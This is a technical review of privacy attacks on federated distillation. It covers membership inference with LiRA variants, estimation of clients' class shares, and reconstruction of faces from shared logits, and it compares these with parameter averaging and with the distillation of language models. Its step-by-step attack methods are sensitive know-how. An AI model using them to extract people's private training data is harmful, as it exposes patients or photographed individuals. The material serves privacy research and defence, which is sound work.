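Shi, Ouyang and Wang's study of federated distillation compares attack results from several papers. For membership inference on CIFAR-100, they cite 92.1% accuracy when the attacker is a server that receives parameters. For attacks by a client in federated distillation, they cite 67.0% from Liu and colleagues and up to 75% from Yang and colleagues. For label distribution inference on CIFAR-10, they measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the estimated and true class shares, where lower means a better estimate. They cite 0.01 for an attack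 on parameters and report 0.02 for their own attack on predictions. They conclude that leakage appears less severe in federated distillation but remains significant.

The studies differ in attacker, model and method. The 92.1% comes from *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, where the server cut one client off from the others' updates, so that the client's model kept adapting to its own data. The server also altered the parameters it sent in order to raise the loss on the target records. If a client had trained on such a record, its next update would bring the loss back down. The same experiments included weaker attackers, all against AlexNet on CIFAR-100.

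| Attacker | What the attacker sees | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Server that interferes with training | Each client's parameters | 92.1% |
| Server that only observes | Each client's parameters | 85.1% |
| Client that interferes with training | Averaged parameters | 76.3% |
| Client that only observes | Averaged parameters | 73.1% |

Client attacks on predictions (67% to 75%) do about as well as client attacks on parameters (73.1% and 76.3%). Most of the gap in the published comparison comes from comparing a server attack with a client attack. The AlexNet models were also badly overfitted, with 99% accuracy on training data and 44% on new images in the tests on single trained models. On DenseNet, the attack by a server that only observed reached 79.2%.

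The difference in label distribution inference can disappear just as easily. When clients had similar mixes of classes, Shi and colleagues' attack had a divergence of 0.01 for DS-FL and Cronus, the same as for parameters, and 0.02 for FedMD.

Abourayya and colleagues compared the schemes using five clients and the same private data. On CIFAR-10, membership inference had an AUC of 0.73 for parameter averaging, 0.61 for soft labels and 0.52 for hard labels. On four other image datasets, including brain scans and chest X-rays, the order was the same and the figures were within 0.03 of the CIFAR-10 values. Hard labels and parameter averaging both reached 77% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 70% for soft labels.

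The attacker with parameters still had an advantage in this experiment. It ran 500 rounds of attacks, while the attacker with predictions saw a client's predictions on only one set of inputs. This is partly a real difference between the schemes, since anyone who holds the parameters can query the model without limit. But clients on CIFAR-10 uploaded labels about 300 times during training, and a server that kept them all would have had more information to use in an attack.

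### Different training

The data processing inequality compares the parameters and predictions of a single model, but a client in federated distillation trains a different model from the one it would train in parameter averaging. Its model never restarts from an average of all clients' models, so it may overfit the private data more. The predictions of an overfitted model can reveal more about that data than the parameters of a lightly trained one.

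In Shi and colleagues' tests of DS-FL, raising the number of local training epochs from 2 to 6 increased the share of training records that the attack identified from 8.1% to 15.4%, at a false alarm rate of 1%. Shao and colleagues' survey compared several schemes on an image task with ten clients.

| Method | What clients send | Test accuracy | Membership inference accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | Parameters | 66.8% | 65.5% |
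| FedPAQ | Parameter updates at 4 bits per number | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| FedMD | Logits | 47.5% | 51.8% |
| FedAvg with random cropping | Parameters | 73.2% | 53.5% |

FedMD leaked much less than FedAvg, but its models were also 19 points less accurate, so some of the privacy improvement may come from their having learned so little. In the last row, each client randomly cropped its training images, which makes them harder for a model to memorise. This removed almost as much leakage as switching to logits and made the model more accurate.

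### Many rounds

Over T rounds, the inequality becomes I(S; Y₁, …, Y_T) ≤ I(S; W₁, …, W_T). The predictions from all rounds can't reveal more than the parameters from all rounds, but they can reveal more than the final parameters alone. Predictions from round 3, for example, depend on the parameters in round 3, which nobody can reconstruct exactly from the final model. A client that publishes only its final model may therefore expose less than a client that sends predictions in every round.

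The ceiling also grows by 640,000 bits per round, reaching 16 million bits after 25 rounds. The actual leak probably grows more slowly, because each round adds only what earlier rounds did not reveal. A client that sends the same predictions twice adds nothing the second time. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, label distribution inference was about as accurate in later rounds as in early ones. One of their membership attacks became weaker before levelling off, which they attribute to distillation reducing overfitting.

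The trend can reverse when parameters are shared. *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* found that updates from later training epochs made attacks substantially more accurate, and suggested that models learn general features first and unusual examples later.

### A server that chooses the public inputs

The inequality holds for any public inputs, but a server that picks them can shrink the gap between what predictions and parameters reveal. It could add (1, −1) to the inputs of the two-weight classifier, or add the broken thermometer's readings to the inputs of the temperature model. It could also add a record that may be in the client's private data. The client would then return its prediction for that record, and under Sablayrolles and colleagues' assumption, the best membership attack needs only that prediction.

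Shi and colleagues' server inserts candidate records in this way. Its best attack on CIFAR-10 was 82.0% accurate when clients had similar mixes of classes. This is close to the 85.1% accuracy of the server that only observed parameters, although the datasets and models were different.

### Secure aggregation

A server in parameter averaging does not have to see each client's parameters. With secure aggregation, every pair of clients agrees on a random number, and one client adds it to its message while the other subtracts it. Suppose three clients want to send 3, 5 and 4. Clients 1 and 2 share the number 7, clients 1 and 3 share 1, and clients 2 and 3 share 10, with the lower-numbered client always adding. They send 11, 8 and −7. These add up to 12, the same as the original values, but no single message reveals a client's value. Clients do this for every parameter, with much larger random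 numbers.

If the server receives only the sum of all clients' parameters, it can't calculate any one client's predictions, so the data processing inequality no longer applies. The server may then learn less about a client than it would from receiving that client's predictions separately.

The AlexNet results give a rough idea of the effect, since a client that sees only the averaged parameters is in a similar position to a server under secure aggregation. The client's accuracy was 73.1%, compared with 85.1% for a server that saw each client's parameters. For the other three models in those experiments, the difference was 4 to 7 percentage points.

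Clients can mask predictions in the same way if the server only needs their average, as in FedMD. Cronus can't use simple masking, because its server has to examine individual predictions to discard outliers. A fair comparison would use secure aggregation for both predictions and parameters or for neither. Secure aggregation also doesn't hide the total, so anyone who receives the averaged model can still test whether a record was in the combined training data, although it is harder to tell which client it came from. *FedAUXfdp* (2022) notes that neither secure multiparty computation, which includes secure aggregation, nor computing on encrypted data protects against membership inference.

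## Inferring membership and label proportions from shared logits

Without secure aggregation, a server in federated distillation receives each client's predictions separately. To find out what an honest-but-curious server can learn from them, Shi and colleagues built a label distribution inference attack, which estimates the share of each class in a client's private data, and a membership inference attack. Their study appeared in *Proceedings on Privacy Enhancing Technologies* in 2025, and the journal's reviewers reproduced its results.

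In each experiment, ten clients trained together using FedMD, DS-FL or Cronus. Shi and colleagues used four datasets: CIFAR-10, CINIC-10 (a larger set of photographs in ten classes), Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and Purchase (shopping records). They divided four fifths of each dataset among the clients and used the rest as the public dataset, which gave each client about 4,000 private photographs for CIFAR-10. In a fifth configuration, the clients held CIFAR-10 photographs and the public dataset came from CIFAR-100. The server picked 5,000 public inputs per round, or 10,000 for CINIC-10.

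Shi and colleagues drew each client's class proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random shares that add up to 1. Its parameter, α, controls how uneven the shares are. At α = 10, a client has roughly equal amounts of every class, while at α = 0.1, a few classes make up most of its data.

### Estimating class shares

Ma et al. (2025), in *Whispers of Data*, note that the label proportions in a training dataset can reveal participants' preferences or a group's characteristics. For example, if the labels are diagnoses, a hospital's label proportions show how common each disease is among its patients.

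The attack works because a classifier that is uncertain about an input gives extra probability to the classes that were most common in its training data. Shi and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 photographs with extra cats and trucks, then ran it on 500 test photographs of each class. For horses, the average probabilities were 0.57 for "horse", 0.22 for "cat" and 0.07 for "truck". A horse looks a little like a cat but hardly like a truck, so resemblance alone can't explain the raised scores.

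The server therefore picks a set D of public inputs with equal numbers from every class, applies softmax to the client's logits z(x) for each input, and averages the results:

p̂ = (1/|D|) Σ softmax(z(x)), summed over the inputs x in D

Because the inputs are balanced, a perfect and fully confident classifier would give every class the same average probability. With a less certain classifier, the average tilts towards the client's own mix of labels. For example, if 77% of a client's photographs show cats, 15% dogs and 8% trucks, and the server sends it one public photograph of each, the client's average prediction would tilt towards cats.

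| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction for the cat photograph | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Prediction for the dog photograph | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| Prediction for the truck photograph | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Average, which is the server's estimate | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| True share | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

The estimate spreads the shares too evenly across classes, but it ranks the classes correctly. Its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true shares is 0.10. Shi and colleagues report the same average divergence for DS-FL on CIFAR-10 at α = 1, after averaging each client's estimates over ten rounds. Randomly generated shares had a divergence of 0.66. The attack's largest error for any one class averaged about 11 percentage points, compared with 20 for the random shares.

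Random shares are an easy baseline to beat. A server could instead guess 10% for each of the ten classes. If each client's shares are one draw from the Dirichlet distribution, this guess has an average divergence of about 0.53 at α = 1, so the attack clearly recovers some information there. At α = 10, the guess has a divergence of about 0.05. The attack did better than that on CIFAR-10 (0.01 to 0.02), but not when the public dataset was CIFAR-100 (0.05 to 0.07) or when clients used FedMD on the shopping records (0.08). The attack is most useful where clients differ. At α = 0.1, its divergence for DS-FL on CIFAR-10 was 0.11, against 1.93 for random shares.

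### The likelihood-ratio test

For membership inference, Shi and colleagues adapted the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. Simpler attacks flag a record as training data if the model is very confident about it, so they do not distinguish records the model has memorised from records that are easy for any model. LiRA tests whether the model is more confident about a record than it would have been without training on it.

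1. The attacker trains many reference models, also called shadow models, on data like the target's. Half of them train on the record in question and half do not.
2. The attacker notes the probability p that each reference model gives to the record's true class, and converts it to φ = ln(p/(1 − p)). On this scale the values roughly follow a normal distribution.
3. The attacker fits one normal distribution to the models that trained on the record and another to the models that did not.
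4. The attacker computes φ for the target model and divides its likelihood under the first distribution by its likelihood under the second. A high ratio points to membership.

Suppose φ for a blurry photograph of a cat averages 0.5 in models that never trained on it and 3 in models that did, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. If the target model gives "cat" a probability of 0.95, φ is 2.94, which is about 20 times as likely for a model that trained on the photograph as for one that didn't. For a sharp photograph, φ might average 4 even in models that never trained on it, so a probability of 0.95 would not suggest membership.

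Training new models for every suspected record takes a lot of computation. The "offline" version of the attack avoids this by training reference models only on data without the record. The attacker then calculates how often such a model would be less confident than the target, which is 99.3% of the time for the blurry photograph and about 15% for the sharp one. Carlini and colleagues found the offline version only slightly weaker, and Shi and colleagues used it.

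### Measuring success

Carlini and colleagues also objected to the usual measure of success, accuracy on equal numbers of members and non-members. An attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else has the same accuracy as one that is right 50.05% of the time about each person, but only the first harms anyone. The simple confidence attack was 60% accurate against a CIFAR-10 model, but only 48% of the 1% of photographs it was most confident about were members.

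They recommend reporting an attack's true positive rate (the share of members it correctly flags) at a low false positive rate (the share of non-members it wrongly flags). In an experiment with 4,000 members and 4,000 non-members, an attack with a 1% false positive rate and a 35.76% true positive rate wrongly flags 40 non-members and correctly flags about 1,430 members. At the same false positive rate, an attack that flags records at random has a true positive rate of 1%.

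### Two substitutes for reference models

LiRA needs reference models that resemble the target model, and these are hard to train in federated distillation. The server doesn't know the client's mix of classes, so it can't collect data with the same mix, and the public dataset may have no labels to train on. A reference model trained on the wrong mix differs from the target on members and non-members alike, which hides the difference that membership makes. Shi and colleagues proposed two ways around this, both of which require the server to place the suspected record in the public dataset so that the client returns a prediction for it.

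The server must therefore already have the record, including its label. The attack can confirm that a known patient's scan was in a hospital's training data, but it can't produce a scan that the server has never seen. It also depends on the server's control over the public dataset. If the clients had fixed the public inputs in advance, the server could not use either method in this form. (Shi and colleagues also found that the attacks became weaker when clients withheld suspicious predictions or added noise in training.)

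The first method, co-op LiRA, uses the other clients' models as reference models. The server already receives their predictions for the suspected record. It runs label distribution inference on every client, keeps those whose estimated class shares diverge from the target's by less than 0.1, and fits the normal distribution to their predictions. This requires no extra training, but it works only if enough clients have similar data and none of them also trained on the record. With ten clients, the server has at most nine reference models, while Carlini and colleagues used up to 256.

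The second method, distillation-based LiRA, makes reference models from the target model. The server trains 32 students on the client's predictions, giving each a random 80% of the round's public inputs and leaving out the suspected record. Each student learns the general behavior of the client's model, but because it has never trained on the private data, it does not fully reproduce that model's extra confidence on those records. If the client's model is much more confident about a record than the students are, the record was probably in its training data.

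### How many records the attacks identify

The table gives the true positive rate of distillation-based LiRA at 1% false positives, for clients with similar mixes of classes (α = 10).

| Private data | Public data | FedMD | DS-FL | Cronus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 20.9% | 35.8% | 32.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 11.2% | 34.6% | 28.3% |
| CINIC-10 | CINIC-10 | 13.8% | 17.3% | 15.9% |
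| Purchase | Purchase | 1.9% | 5.9% | 2.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 3.1% | 1.9% | 1.7% |

The distillation attack identified more than a third of the private photographs in one setting and did little better than chance in another. For DS-FL, its success barely changed when the public photographs came from another collection. Co-op LiRA was usually weaker, at 22.0% for DS-FL on CIFAR-10, but it did better than the distillation attack on the shopping records when clients used FedMD (5.9%).

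Shi and colleagues don't explain why Fashion-MNIST leaks so little, but less overfitting is a likely reason. A client training alone reached 78.8% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST and 54.6% on CIFAR-10, so Fashion-MNIST was probably easier to learn without memorising individual images. Overfitting can't be the whole explanation, because clients on CINIC-10 reached only 39.3% yet leaked less than those on CIFAR-10. The clients also used a different network for each dataset.

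Membership inference became harder as client data became more skewed. For DS-FL on CIFAR-10, the true positive rate fell from 35.8% at α = 10 to 29.3% at α = 1 and 12.9% at α = 0.1. A model trained mostly on trucks classifies every truck with high confidence, including trucks it never trained on, so high confidence is weaker evidence that a particular photograph was in the training data. But skew also gives an attacker more to learn from label distribution inference, so a client with an unusual mix of classes may reveal less about its individual records and more about its data as a whole.

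More public inputs increased the leak, though slowly.

| Public inputs per round | True positive rate at 1% false positives | Divergence of estimated class shares |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.3% | 0.10 |
| 7,500 | 31.8% | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 32.0% | 0.07 |

Doubling the message size raised the true positive rate by less than 3 percentage points. The server needs just one prediction for the suspected record, so the extra inputs helped only by making the students and the averages slightly more accurate.

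Longer local training had a larger effect. Almost all of the increase in the true positive rate between 2 and 6 epochs came from the first two extra epochs, which raised it from 8.1% to 14.6%. Over the same range, the divergence of the estimated class shares fell from 0.15 to 0.09.

The membership results in the first table come from the first round, when clients had trained on their own data for 20 epochs and had not yet learned from one another. Later rounds had only 5 epochs of local training, and the distillation-based attack became weaker, while co-op LiRA stayed about as strong. The highest figures therefore apply to the round when clients' data was most exposed, but a server can carry out the attack using that round alone.

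### Why the protocols differ

Shi and colleagues attribute FedMD's lower leakage in most settings to its clients training first on the labelled public dataset. For label distribution inference, this early training on balanced data acts as a regulariser. On CIFAR-10 at α = 1, the divergence was 0.17 for FedMD and 0.10 for DS-FL. When the public dataset was CIFAR-100, the two were nearly equal (0.11 and 0.10), which fits this explanation.

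Early public training also affects membership inference. The server has put its suspected records in the public dataset, so FedMD clients train on both members and non-members. Their predictions for the two groups become more similar, which makes members harder to identify. If the public data had no labels, clients would skip this step and lose the protection. This doesn't explain why FedMD leaked more than the other two protocols on Fashion-MNIST.

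The difference between DS-FL and Cronus is harder to explain. Shi and colleagues note that Cronus clients upload probabilities instead of logits, which they say makes it harder for the server to train students that closely match the client. But probabilities determine the logits up to a common offset, and Itahara and colleagues' original DS-FL also uploads probabilities.

The way the server combines predictions cannot explain the difference either. In the first round, clients upload their predictions before the server combines anything, so DS-FL and Cronus clients have trained on the same private data in the same way. If the form of the upload does not explain the gap, it must come from random variation in training the clients or the students. Co-op LiRA, which needs no students, gave similar results for the two protocols (22.0% and 20.4%).

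### When few of the suspects are members

Even with a true positive rate of 35.8%, the server can't tell how many of the flagged records are false alarms without knowing how many of its suspects were members. The table shows the share of flagged records that are really members, calculated from the DS-FL results at 1% false positives.

| Share of suspected records that are members | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST |
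|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 65% |
| 10% | 80% | 17% |
| 1% | 27% | 2% |

Shi and colleagues tested equal numbers of members and non-members, as in the first row. A server that checks a whole city's patients against one clinic's data is closer to the last row. Its odds are better if it already suspects that a few particular patients are in the data.

Jebreel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, argue that most evaluations of LiRA overstate its power. In their experiments, standard protections against overfitting, such as random changes to the training images, weakened the attack considerably and made the models more accurate. Starting from a pretrained model weakened the attack further. An attacker also must choose the cutoff for flagging records without knowing which are members. When they estimated the cutoff from reference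 models, the false positive rate missed its target, and the share of flagged records that were actually members often fell sharply.

They also repeated the attack on models that differed only in random details of training. At very low false positive rates it flagged quite different records each time, but it ranked records from most to least exposed more consistently. These experiments did not involve federated distillation, but clients that train a network on 4,000 photographs each are likely to overfit, so Shi and colleagues' rates for CIFAR-10 may be too high for well-regularised clients. A client can roughly estimate its risk without running an attack by computing the ratio between its model's loss on new data and its loss on training data, which closely tracked LiRA's success.

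### Earlier attacks on federated distillation

Earlier work mostly assumed that the attacker was a client. In FD-Leaks (2022), as Shi and colleagues describe it, a malicious client uses its own model as the reference. The client knows which records that model trained on, so it can train a classifier to tell members from non-members by their predictions, then apply the classifier to the other clients' predictions. In MIA-FedDL (2023), the malicious client instead trains reference models on a separate dataset.

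Wang, Wu and Guan (2024) proposed GradDiff, an attack that compares gradients, and GradDrift, an active version in which the attacker also tunes the target model with gradients. Shi and colleagues note that either a client or the server can carry out GradDiff, and cite accuracies of 67.1% and 79.1% on CIFAR-10 for two protocols other than their own three.

MIA-FedDL and GradDiff both need a dataset that resembles the target's private data. Shi and colleagues consider this unrealistic when clients differ, so they did not run either attack in their experiments. It is therefore unclear how much their own attacks improve on these two when such a dataset exists.

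### Records that leak through a student

In federated distillation, each client learns from the others' predictions, so someone who obtains one client's final model might find traces of another client's records in it, even if the server is trustworthy. Jagielski and colleagues studied the simplest case, with one teacher and one student. They trained the teacher on 30,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and, after removing near-duplicates, trained the student on the teacher's soft labels for 14,725 others.

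One study ran LiRA against the student to identify the teacher's training records. In the strongest version, the attacker imitates the whole process, training reference teachers and distilling a reference student from each. Distillation reduced the attack's average success but gave many records almost no protection. For 5% of the CIFAR-10 records, attack accuracy fell by less than 8 percentage points. Records that were easy to identify from the teacher also tended to be easy to identify from the student.

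In one example, Jagielski and colleagues could tell with 73% accuracy whether a teacher had trained on a photograph of a red parrot, labelled "bird", by looking at its predictions for ten other photographs. Two of these showed birds. The rest showed objects of a similar red colour, to which a teacher trained on the parrot gave a slightly higher bird score. Most of the information was in the bird logit on a handful of inputs. The attack did no better than chance when the researchers used the logits for the photographs' own classes and did not filter out uninformative inputs.

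A server could therefore learn something about a record without placing it in the public dataset, if some public inputs resemble it in the right way. This takes much more computation, since the attack used 4,000 reference models. Attacking the student worked better than attacking the soft labels it was trained on. The student can't contain more information about the teacher's data than the labels did, so training must have made that information easier to extract.

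Jagielski and colleagues also found that the leak grew when they put the near-duplicates back, so that the student's inputs included close copies of the teacher's. Lowering the distillation temperature from 4 to 0.1 cut the true positive rate of attacks on students about fourfold at a false positive rate of 0.1%, with little change in accuracy. The sharpening step in DS-FL, which also uses a temperature of 0.1, might have a similar effect on clients' models. It does not protect clients from the server, which sees their predictions before sharpening them.

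This also explains a limit of Shi and colleagues' distillation-based LiRA, which works best when students lose the teacher's extra confidence on its training records. For records that keep most of their exposure after distillation, the students are confident too, so the gap between teacher and student that reveals membership narrows.

### Distilled language models

Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) extended the question to language models in *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*. They divided 11,000 instructions and answers in half, fine-tuned large models on one half, and distilled them into smaller ones using the other. They tested six distillation methods and seven membership attacks. For every distillation method, at least one attack reached an AUC of 0.60 or more against the largest GPT-2 student and 0.64 or more against the largest OPT student, where guessing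 gives 0.5.

The results look different at low false positive rates. The table averages the true positive rate at 1% false positives over the attacks.

| Family of models | Teacher | Students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 18.4% | 1.6% |
| OPT | 37.4% | 1.8% |

Distillation removed most of the attacks' ability to identify members with confidence, but attacks on the students still did better than chance. Smaller students leaked less but also performed worse.

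The method that trained students on text written by the teacher leaked the most at low false positive rates. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the teacher had memorised parts of its private data and repeated them in its answers, so the student trained on private sentences. In Abourayya and colleagues' image experiments, hard labels leaked less than soft ones. Text is also made of hard labels, one per token, but a long enough sequence of them can reproduce a record, which a single class label can't.

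Both halves of the instructions came from one dataset. This favours the attacker, since Jagielski and colleagues found that more leaks when the teacher's and student's data are similar. A public dataset on other subjects might expose less. The ease of identifying members was also a poor guide to how much students copied. Classification and questions about a given passage were among the tasks where members were hardest to identify, but students reproduced the most of the teacher's private text on these tasks.

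Cui, Zhang and Pei (2025), in *On Membership Inference Attacks in Knowledge Distillation*, compared 12 teacher-student pairs and found that students exposed training records more than their teachers did, although overall attack accuracy was similar. They count the teacher's data as part of the student's training data, so the result is weak evidence about students that learn only from predictions on public inputs.

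Private data can also enter distillation through the teacher's input. In on-policy distillation, the student generates an answer and the teacher provides next-token probabilities for each position. In some versions, the teacher's input includes a reference answer that the student isn't given, such as a doctor's confidential notes on a case. Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker who already has a case and its reference answer can tell if they were used in this kind of training, in *Leaky Students*.

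In a mathematics experiment, the probability the student assigned to the reference answer was barely better than chance as a signal, with an AUC of 0.516. Lu and colleagues instead sampled eight new answers from the student for each case and compared the student's probability for each token with the highest probability from any of eight reference models. The student's probability was higher than every reference model's on only about 7% of tokens. Their score gives full weight to those tokens and a small negative weight to the rest. The average AUC was 0.875 across fifteen students trained on mathematics, medical questions or programming.

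The attacker in these experiments had considerable advantages, including access to the original pretrained model, the teacher and the training settings. The student had also trained on the question from each case, so some of the signal may come from the question rather than from the teacher's use of the confidential answer.

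## Reconstructing private inputs from predictions

The membership attacks by Shi and colleagues work only on records the server already has. A reconstruction attack tries to produce a private record the server has never seen. Reconstruction is hard in federated distillation because the server receives predictions only for public inputs.

An attacker who has the prediction for a private image can use a known method to reconstruct the image. The attacker runs many similar images through the classifier and trains a second network, called an inversion network, to turn each prediction back into the image that produced it. Takahashi, Liu and Liu (2023) adapted this method to federated distillation in *Breaching FedMD*. Their paired-logits inversion attack targets clients that train face recognisers, in which each class is one person.

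### Paired-logits inversion

The attack needs a public dataset that contains ordinary photographs of people who are not targets and altered photographs of everyone, including the targets, labeled with their names. For example, the server might have a photograph of Anna in a face mask, while one client has private photographs of her without the mask.

1. The server trains its own classifier on the public dataset and runs it on the ordinary photographs of non-targets. It now has a pair of predictions for each photograph, its own and the client's.
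2. The server trains an inversion network to turn each pair back into the photograph.
3. The server works out what pair an ordinary photograph of Anna would produce and feeds it to the network, which returns an image.
4. The server does this for every client and keeps the image that differs most from the others and has the least noise. Only a client with photographs of Anna should yield a distinctive face.

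Step 3 uses what Takahashi and colleagues call the confidence gap. The client has trained on Anna's uncovered face and the server has not, so the client should be sure of an ordinary photograph of her and the server unsure. The attack looks for the pair of soft labels that maximises

Q = c(Anna) + s(Anna) + αH(s)

where c is the client's soft label, s is the server's, H is the entropy and α is 5. The best c gives Anna a probability of 1. The best s gives her e^(1/α) / (J − 1 + e^(1/α)), where J is the number of people the classifier can name. With 1,000 people, that is 0.122%, against 0.100% for everyone else, so the server's soft label is almost uniform.

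This ideal pair is the same for every client, so it contains no information about Anna's face. The inversion network has to supply that information, and it must have learned it from the client's predictions for photographs of strangers. A client that has learned Anna's face will give a slightly higher "Anna" score to strangers who look like her, and the network presumably learns which features go with that score.

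The server also guides the reconstruction with a "prior" image. To make it, the server trains an image-translation network to remove masks, applies it to the public photographs of Anna, and averages the output. Training penalizes the inversion network for producing images too far from this average.

### How many faces the attack recovered

Takahashi and colleagues used three face datasets. The public photographs of the targets were blurred in FaceScrub and had masks added by software in LFW. In Large-Age-Gap (LAG), the public photographs showed celebrities when young, and the private ones showed them as adults. Each test had 200 targets, and every picture was 64 by 64 pixels.

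They counted a face as recovered if the image was closer to the average of that person's private photographs than to the average of any other target's private photographs or of anyone's public photographs. They measured closeness with SSIM, a structural similarity score that equals 1 for identical images. Random guessing would succeed less than 1% of the time. The table shows the share of faces recovered from ten clients. The first four rows are attacks on FedMD.

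| Attack | FaceScrub | LAG | LFW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier inversion method, without pairing | 7.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| New attack, client's predictions only, no prior | 55.5% | 57.0% | 71.5% |
| New attack, paired predictions, no prior | 70.0% | 65.5% | 76.5% |
| New attack, paired predictions and prior | 74.5% | 63.5% | 79.0% |
| Gradient inversion under parameter averaging | 95.0% | 98.5% | 85.5% |

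Adding the server's predictions raised the success rate by only 5 to 14.5 points, so pairing cannot account for most of the gap between the first and fourth rows. The earlier method trained one inversion network on all the clients' predictions together, while the new attack trains one per client and then picks the most distinctive image, which probably explains much of the difference.

The attack did worse against DS-FL, where the public photographs have no labels. It recovered 62.5% of faces on FaceScrub but only 15.0% on LAG and 15.5% on LFW. The earlier method did slightly better on LFW (17.5%).

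Gradient inversion recovered more faces on all three collections than the paired attack without its prior, but the gradient attacker had to know in advance how many people each client's data contained. Takahashi and colleagues prove that the gradient for an input contains at least as much information about that input as the model's output does. This does not settle whether sharing gradients reveals more about private data than sharing outputs, because clients in federated distillation send outputs for public inputs, not private ones.

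### How much came from the client

Some of the attack's success came from the public photographs. Takahashi and colleagues found that, on all three collections, the prior images were closer to the private photographs than the attack's reconstructions were. On LFW, the SSIM was 0.923 for the priors and 0.476 for the reconstructions. The server can make the priors without receiving anything from a client. LFW's masks were added digitally, so a masked public picture may even be the same photograph as a private one.

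Giving the prior more weight raised the success rate on LFW to 100%, higher than for gradient inversion. On LAG it cut the success rate to 2%, because the translation network could not predict how a young face would age. The third row of the table, which leaves out the prior, is therefore the best measure of how much the logits alone leaked.

The server also chooses the temperature for converting logits to probabilities. On FaceScrub, changing it affected the two measures of success in opposite ways.

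| Temperature | Faces recovered | Average SSIM with private photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 38.5% | 0.898 |
| 1 | 64.0% | 0.820 |
| 3 | 74.5% | 0.560 |
| 5 | 87.5% | 0.449 |

A smooth, average-looking face resembles almost everyone's photographs, so it can score well on SSIM without identifying anyone. Higher temperatures magnify the client's small scores for the wrong people. Images reconstructed at higher temperatures kept more of each person's distinctive features but were noisier, so the recovery rate was highest where image quality was worst.

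The clients' networks in these tests had only one convolutional layer and one linear layer. Such a network scores an input roughly by comparing it with a template for each person, which it learns from that person's photographs. This may make faces easier to recover than they would be from a deeper network. The attack also succeeded less often with less public data. When the number of targets rose from 200 to 500, leaving fewer public photographs, the success rate fell from 63.5% to 47.4% on LAG and by smaller amounts on the other two collections.

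### Training an image generator on the client's answers

The server in the paired-logits attack follows the protocol and only analyses what it receives. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Leakage from Logits Attack and Its Defense in Federated Distillation*, gave the server a more active role. They describe their attack, L-Attack, as the first of its kind, although the paired-logits attack appeared a year earlier.

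L-Attack adapts generative adversarial networks, in which one network generates images and another, the discriminator, scores them. The server runs the generator and uses the client's model as the discriminator. It slips generated images into the public dataset, and the client's logits show how strongly its model associates each image with a chosen class, such as the digit 0. The server then adjusts the generator to raise the score for that class.

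To adjust the generator, the server needs the gradient of the loss with respect to each generated image, but it can't calculate this without the client's weights. It estimates the gradient by sending slightly altered copies of the image x:

∂L/∂x ≈ (d/m) Σᵢ [(L(x + εuᵢ) − L(x)) / ε] uᵢ

Here d is the number of pixel values, each uᵢ is a random direction of length 1, and ε, the size of the change, was 0.1. If a change of 0.1 in some direction lowers the loss from 2.0 to 1.9, the slope in that direction is −1, and the server moves the image further that way. Xiao and colleagues tried between 5 and 20 directions per image, and a handwritten digit from MNIST has 784 pixels, so each estimate is rough.

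In a round when it attacks, the server sends the target client's own logits back to that client instead of the average, so that the client's training continues normally. The server breaks the protocol by presenting one client's logits as the average, though Xiao and colleagues call the server "semi-honest".

In the experiments on handwritten digits and clothes, each client held two classes, and the public dataset contained no examples of the target client's classes. The generated images still resembled the right digits and garments. In a test on CelebA faces, the server had no useful public data and started from dummy images. L-Attack therefore needs much less from the public dataset than the paired-logits attack does, but only because the server can add its own images.

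Xiao and colleagues ran generated and private images through VGG-16 and measured the cosine similarity of its internal activations. The similarity was 0.962 for digits, 0.923 for clothes and 0.948 for faces, while images of random noise scored below zero. Noise is a weak comparison, since almost any picture of a face is more like another face than noise is. Without a comparison to real faces from outside the client's data, it is unclear from the 0.948 score whether the generator had captured the people in the private photographs or just what a face looks like. Xiao and colleagues concede that the attack struggles to reproduce the raw data fully and may reveal only some of its features.

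### A typical face or a particular photograph

Neither attack has been shown to let a server recover a particular training photograph. Takahashi and colleagues note that their method produces "representative data of each class" and not an accurate copy of any private image. Their success measure could not have detected a copy, because it compares each reconstruction with an average of the person's photographs.

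*Quantifying and Defending against the Privacy Risk in Logit-based Federated Learning* also objects that the paired-logits attack reconstructs only class representations and depends on public data that resembles the private data. That paper's own attack, AdaMSA, works with unrelated public data, but it copies the client model's behavior and does not reconstruct images. In *SoK*, a survey of reconstruction attacks on image models, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that the field has no agreed definition or measure of reconstruction. They add that some researchers argue attacks on a finished model can recover only a representative sample of each class.

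How much a typical image of a class reveals depends on what the class represents. If each class is a person, the image shows what that person looks like, which is a serious leak even if no such photograph exists. A typical chest X-ray for the class "pneumonia" shows what the disease looks like without exposing any patient. But if a class has only one training record, its typical image may be nearly the same as that record.

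One way to tell the two kinds of reconstruction apart would be to remove a photograph from the private data, train the client again and repeat the attack. If the same image comes out, the attack has recovered something about the class. Wen and colleagues use a related definition of memorisation, which they take from earlier work:

mem(z) = P(correct on z, trained with z) − P(correct on z, trained without z)

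If models classify a blurry photograph correctly 90% of the time when they have trained on it and 20% of the time when they have not, its score is 0.7. A sharp photograph might score only 0.01, in which case an attack on predictions could recover little about it beyond what the rest of the class reveals.

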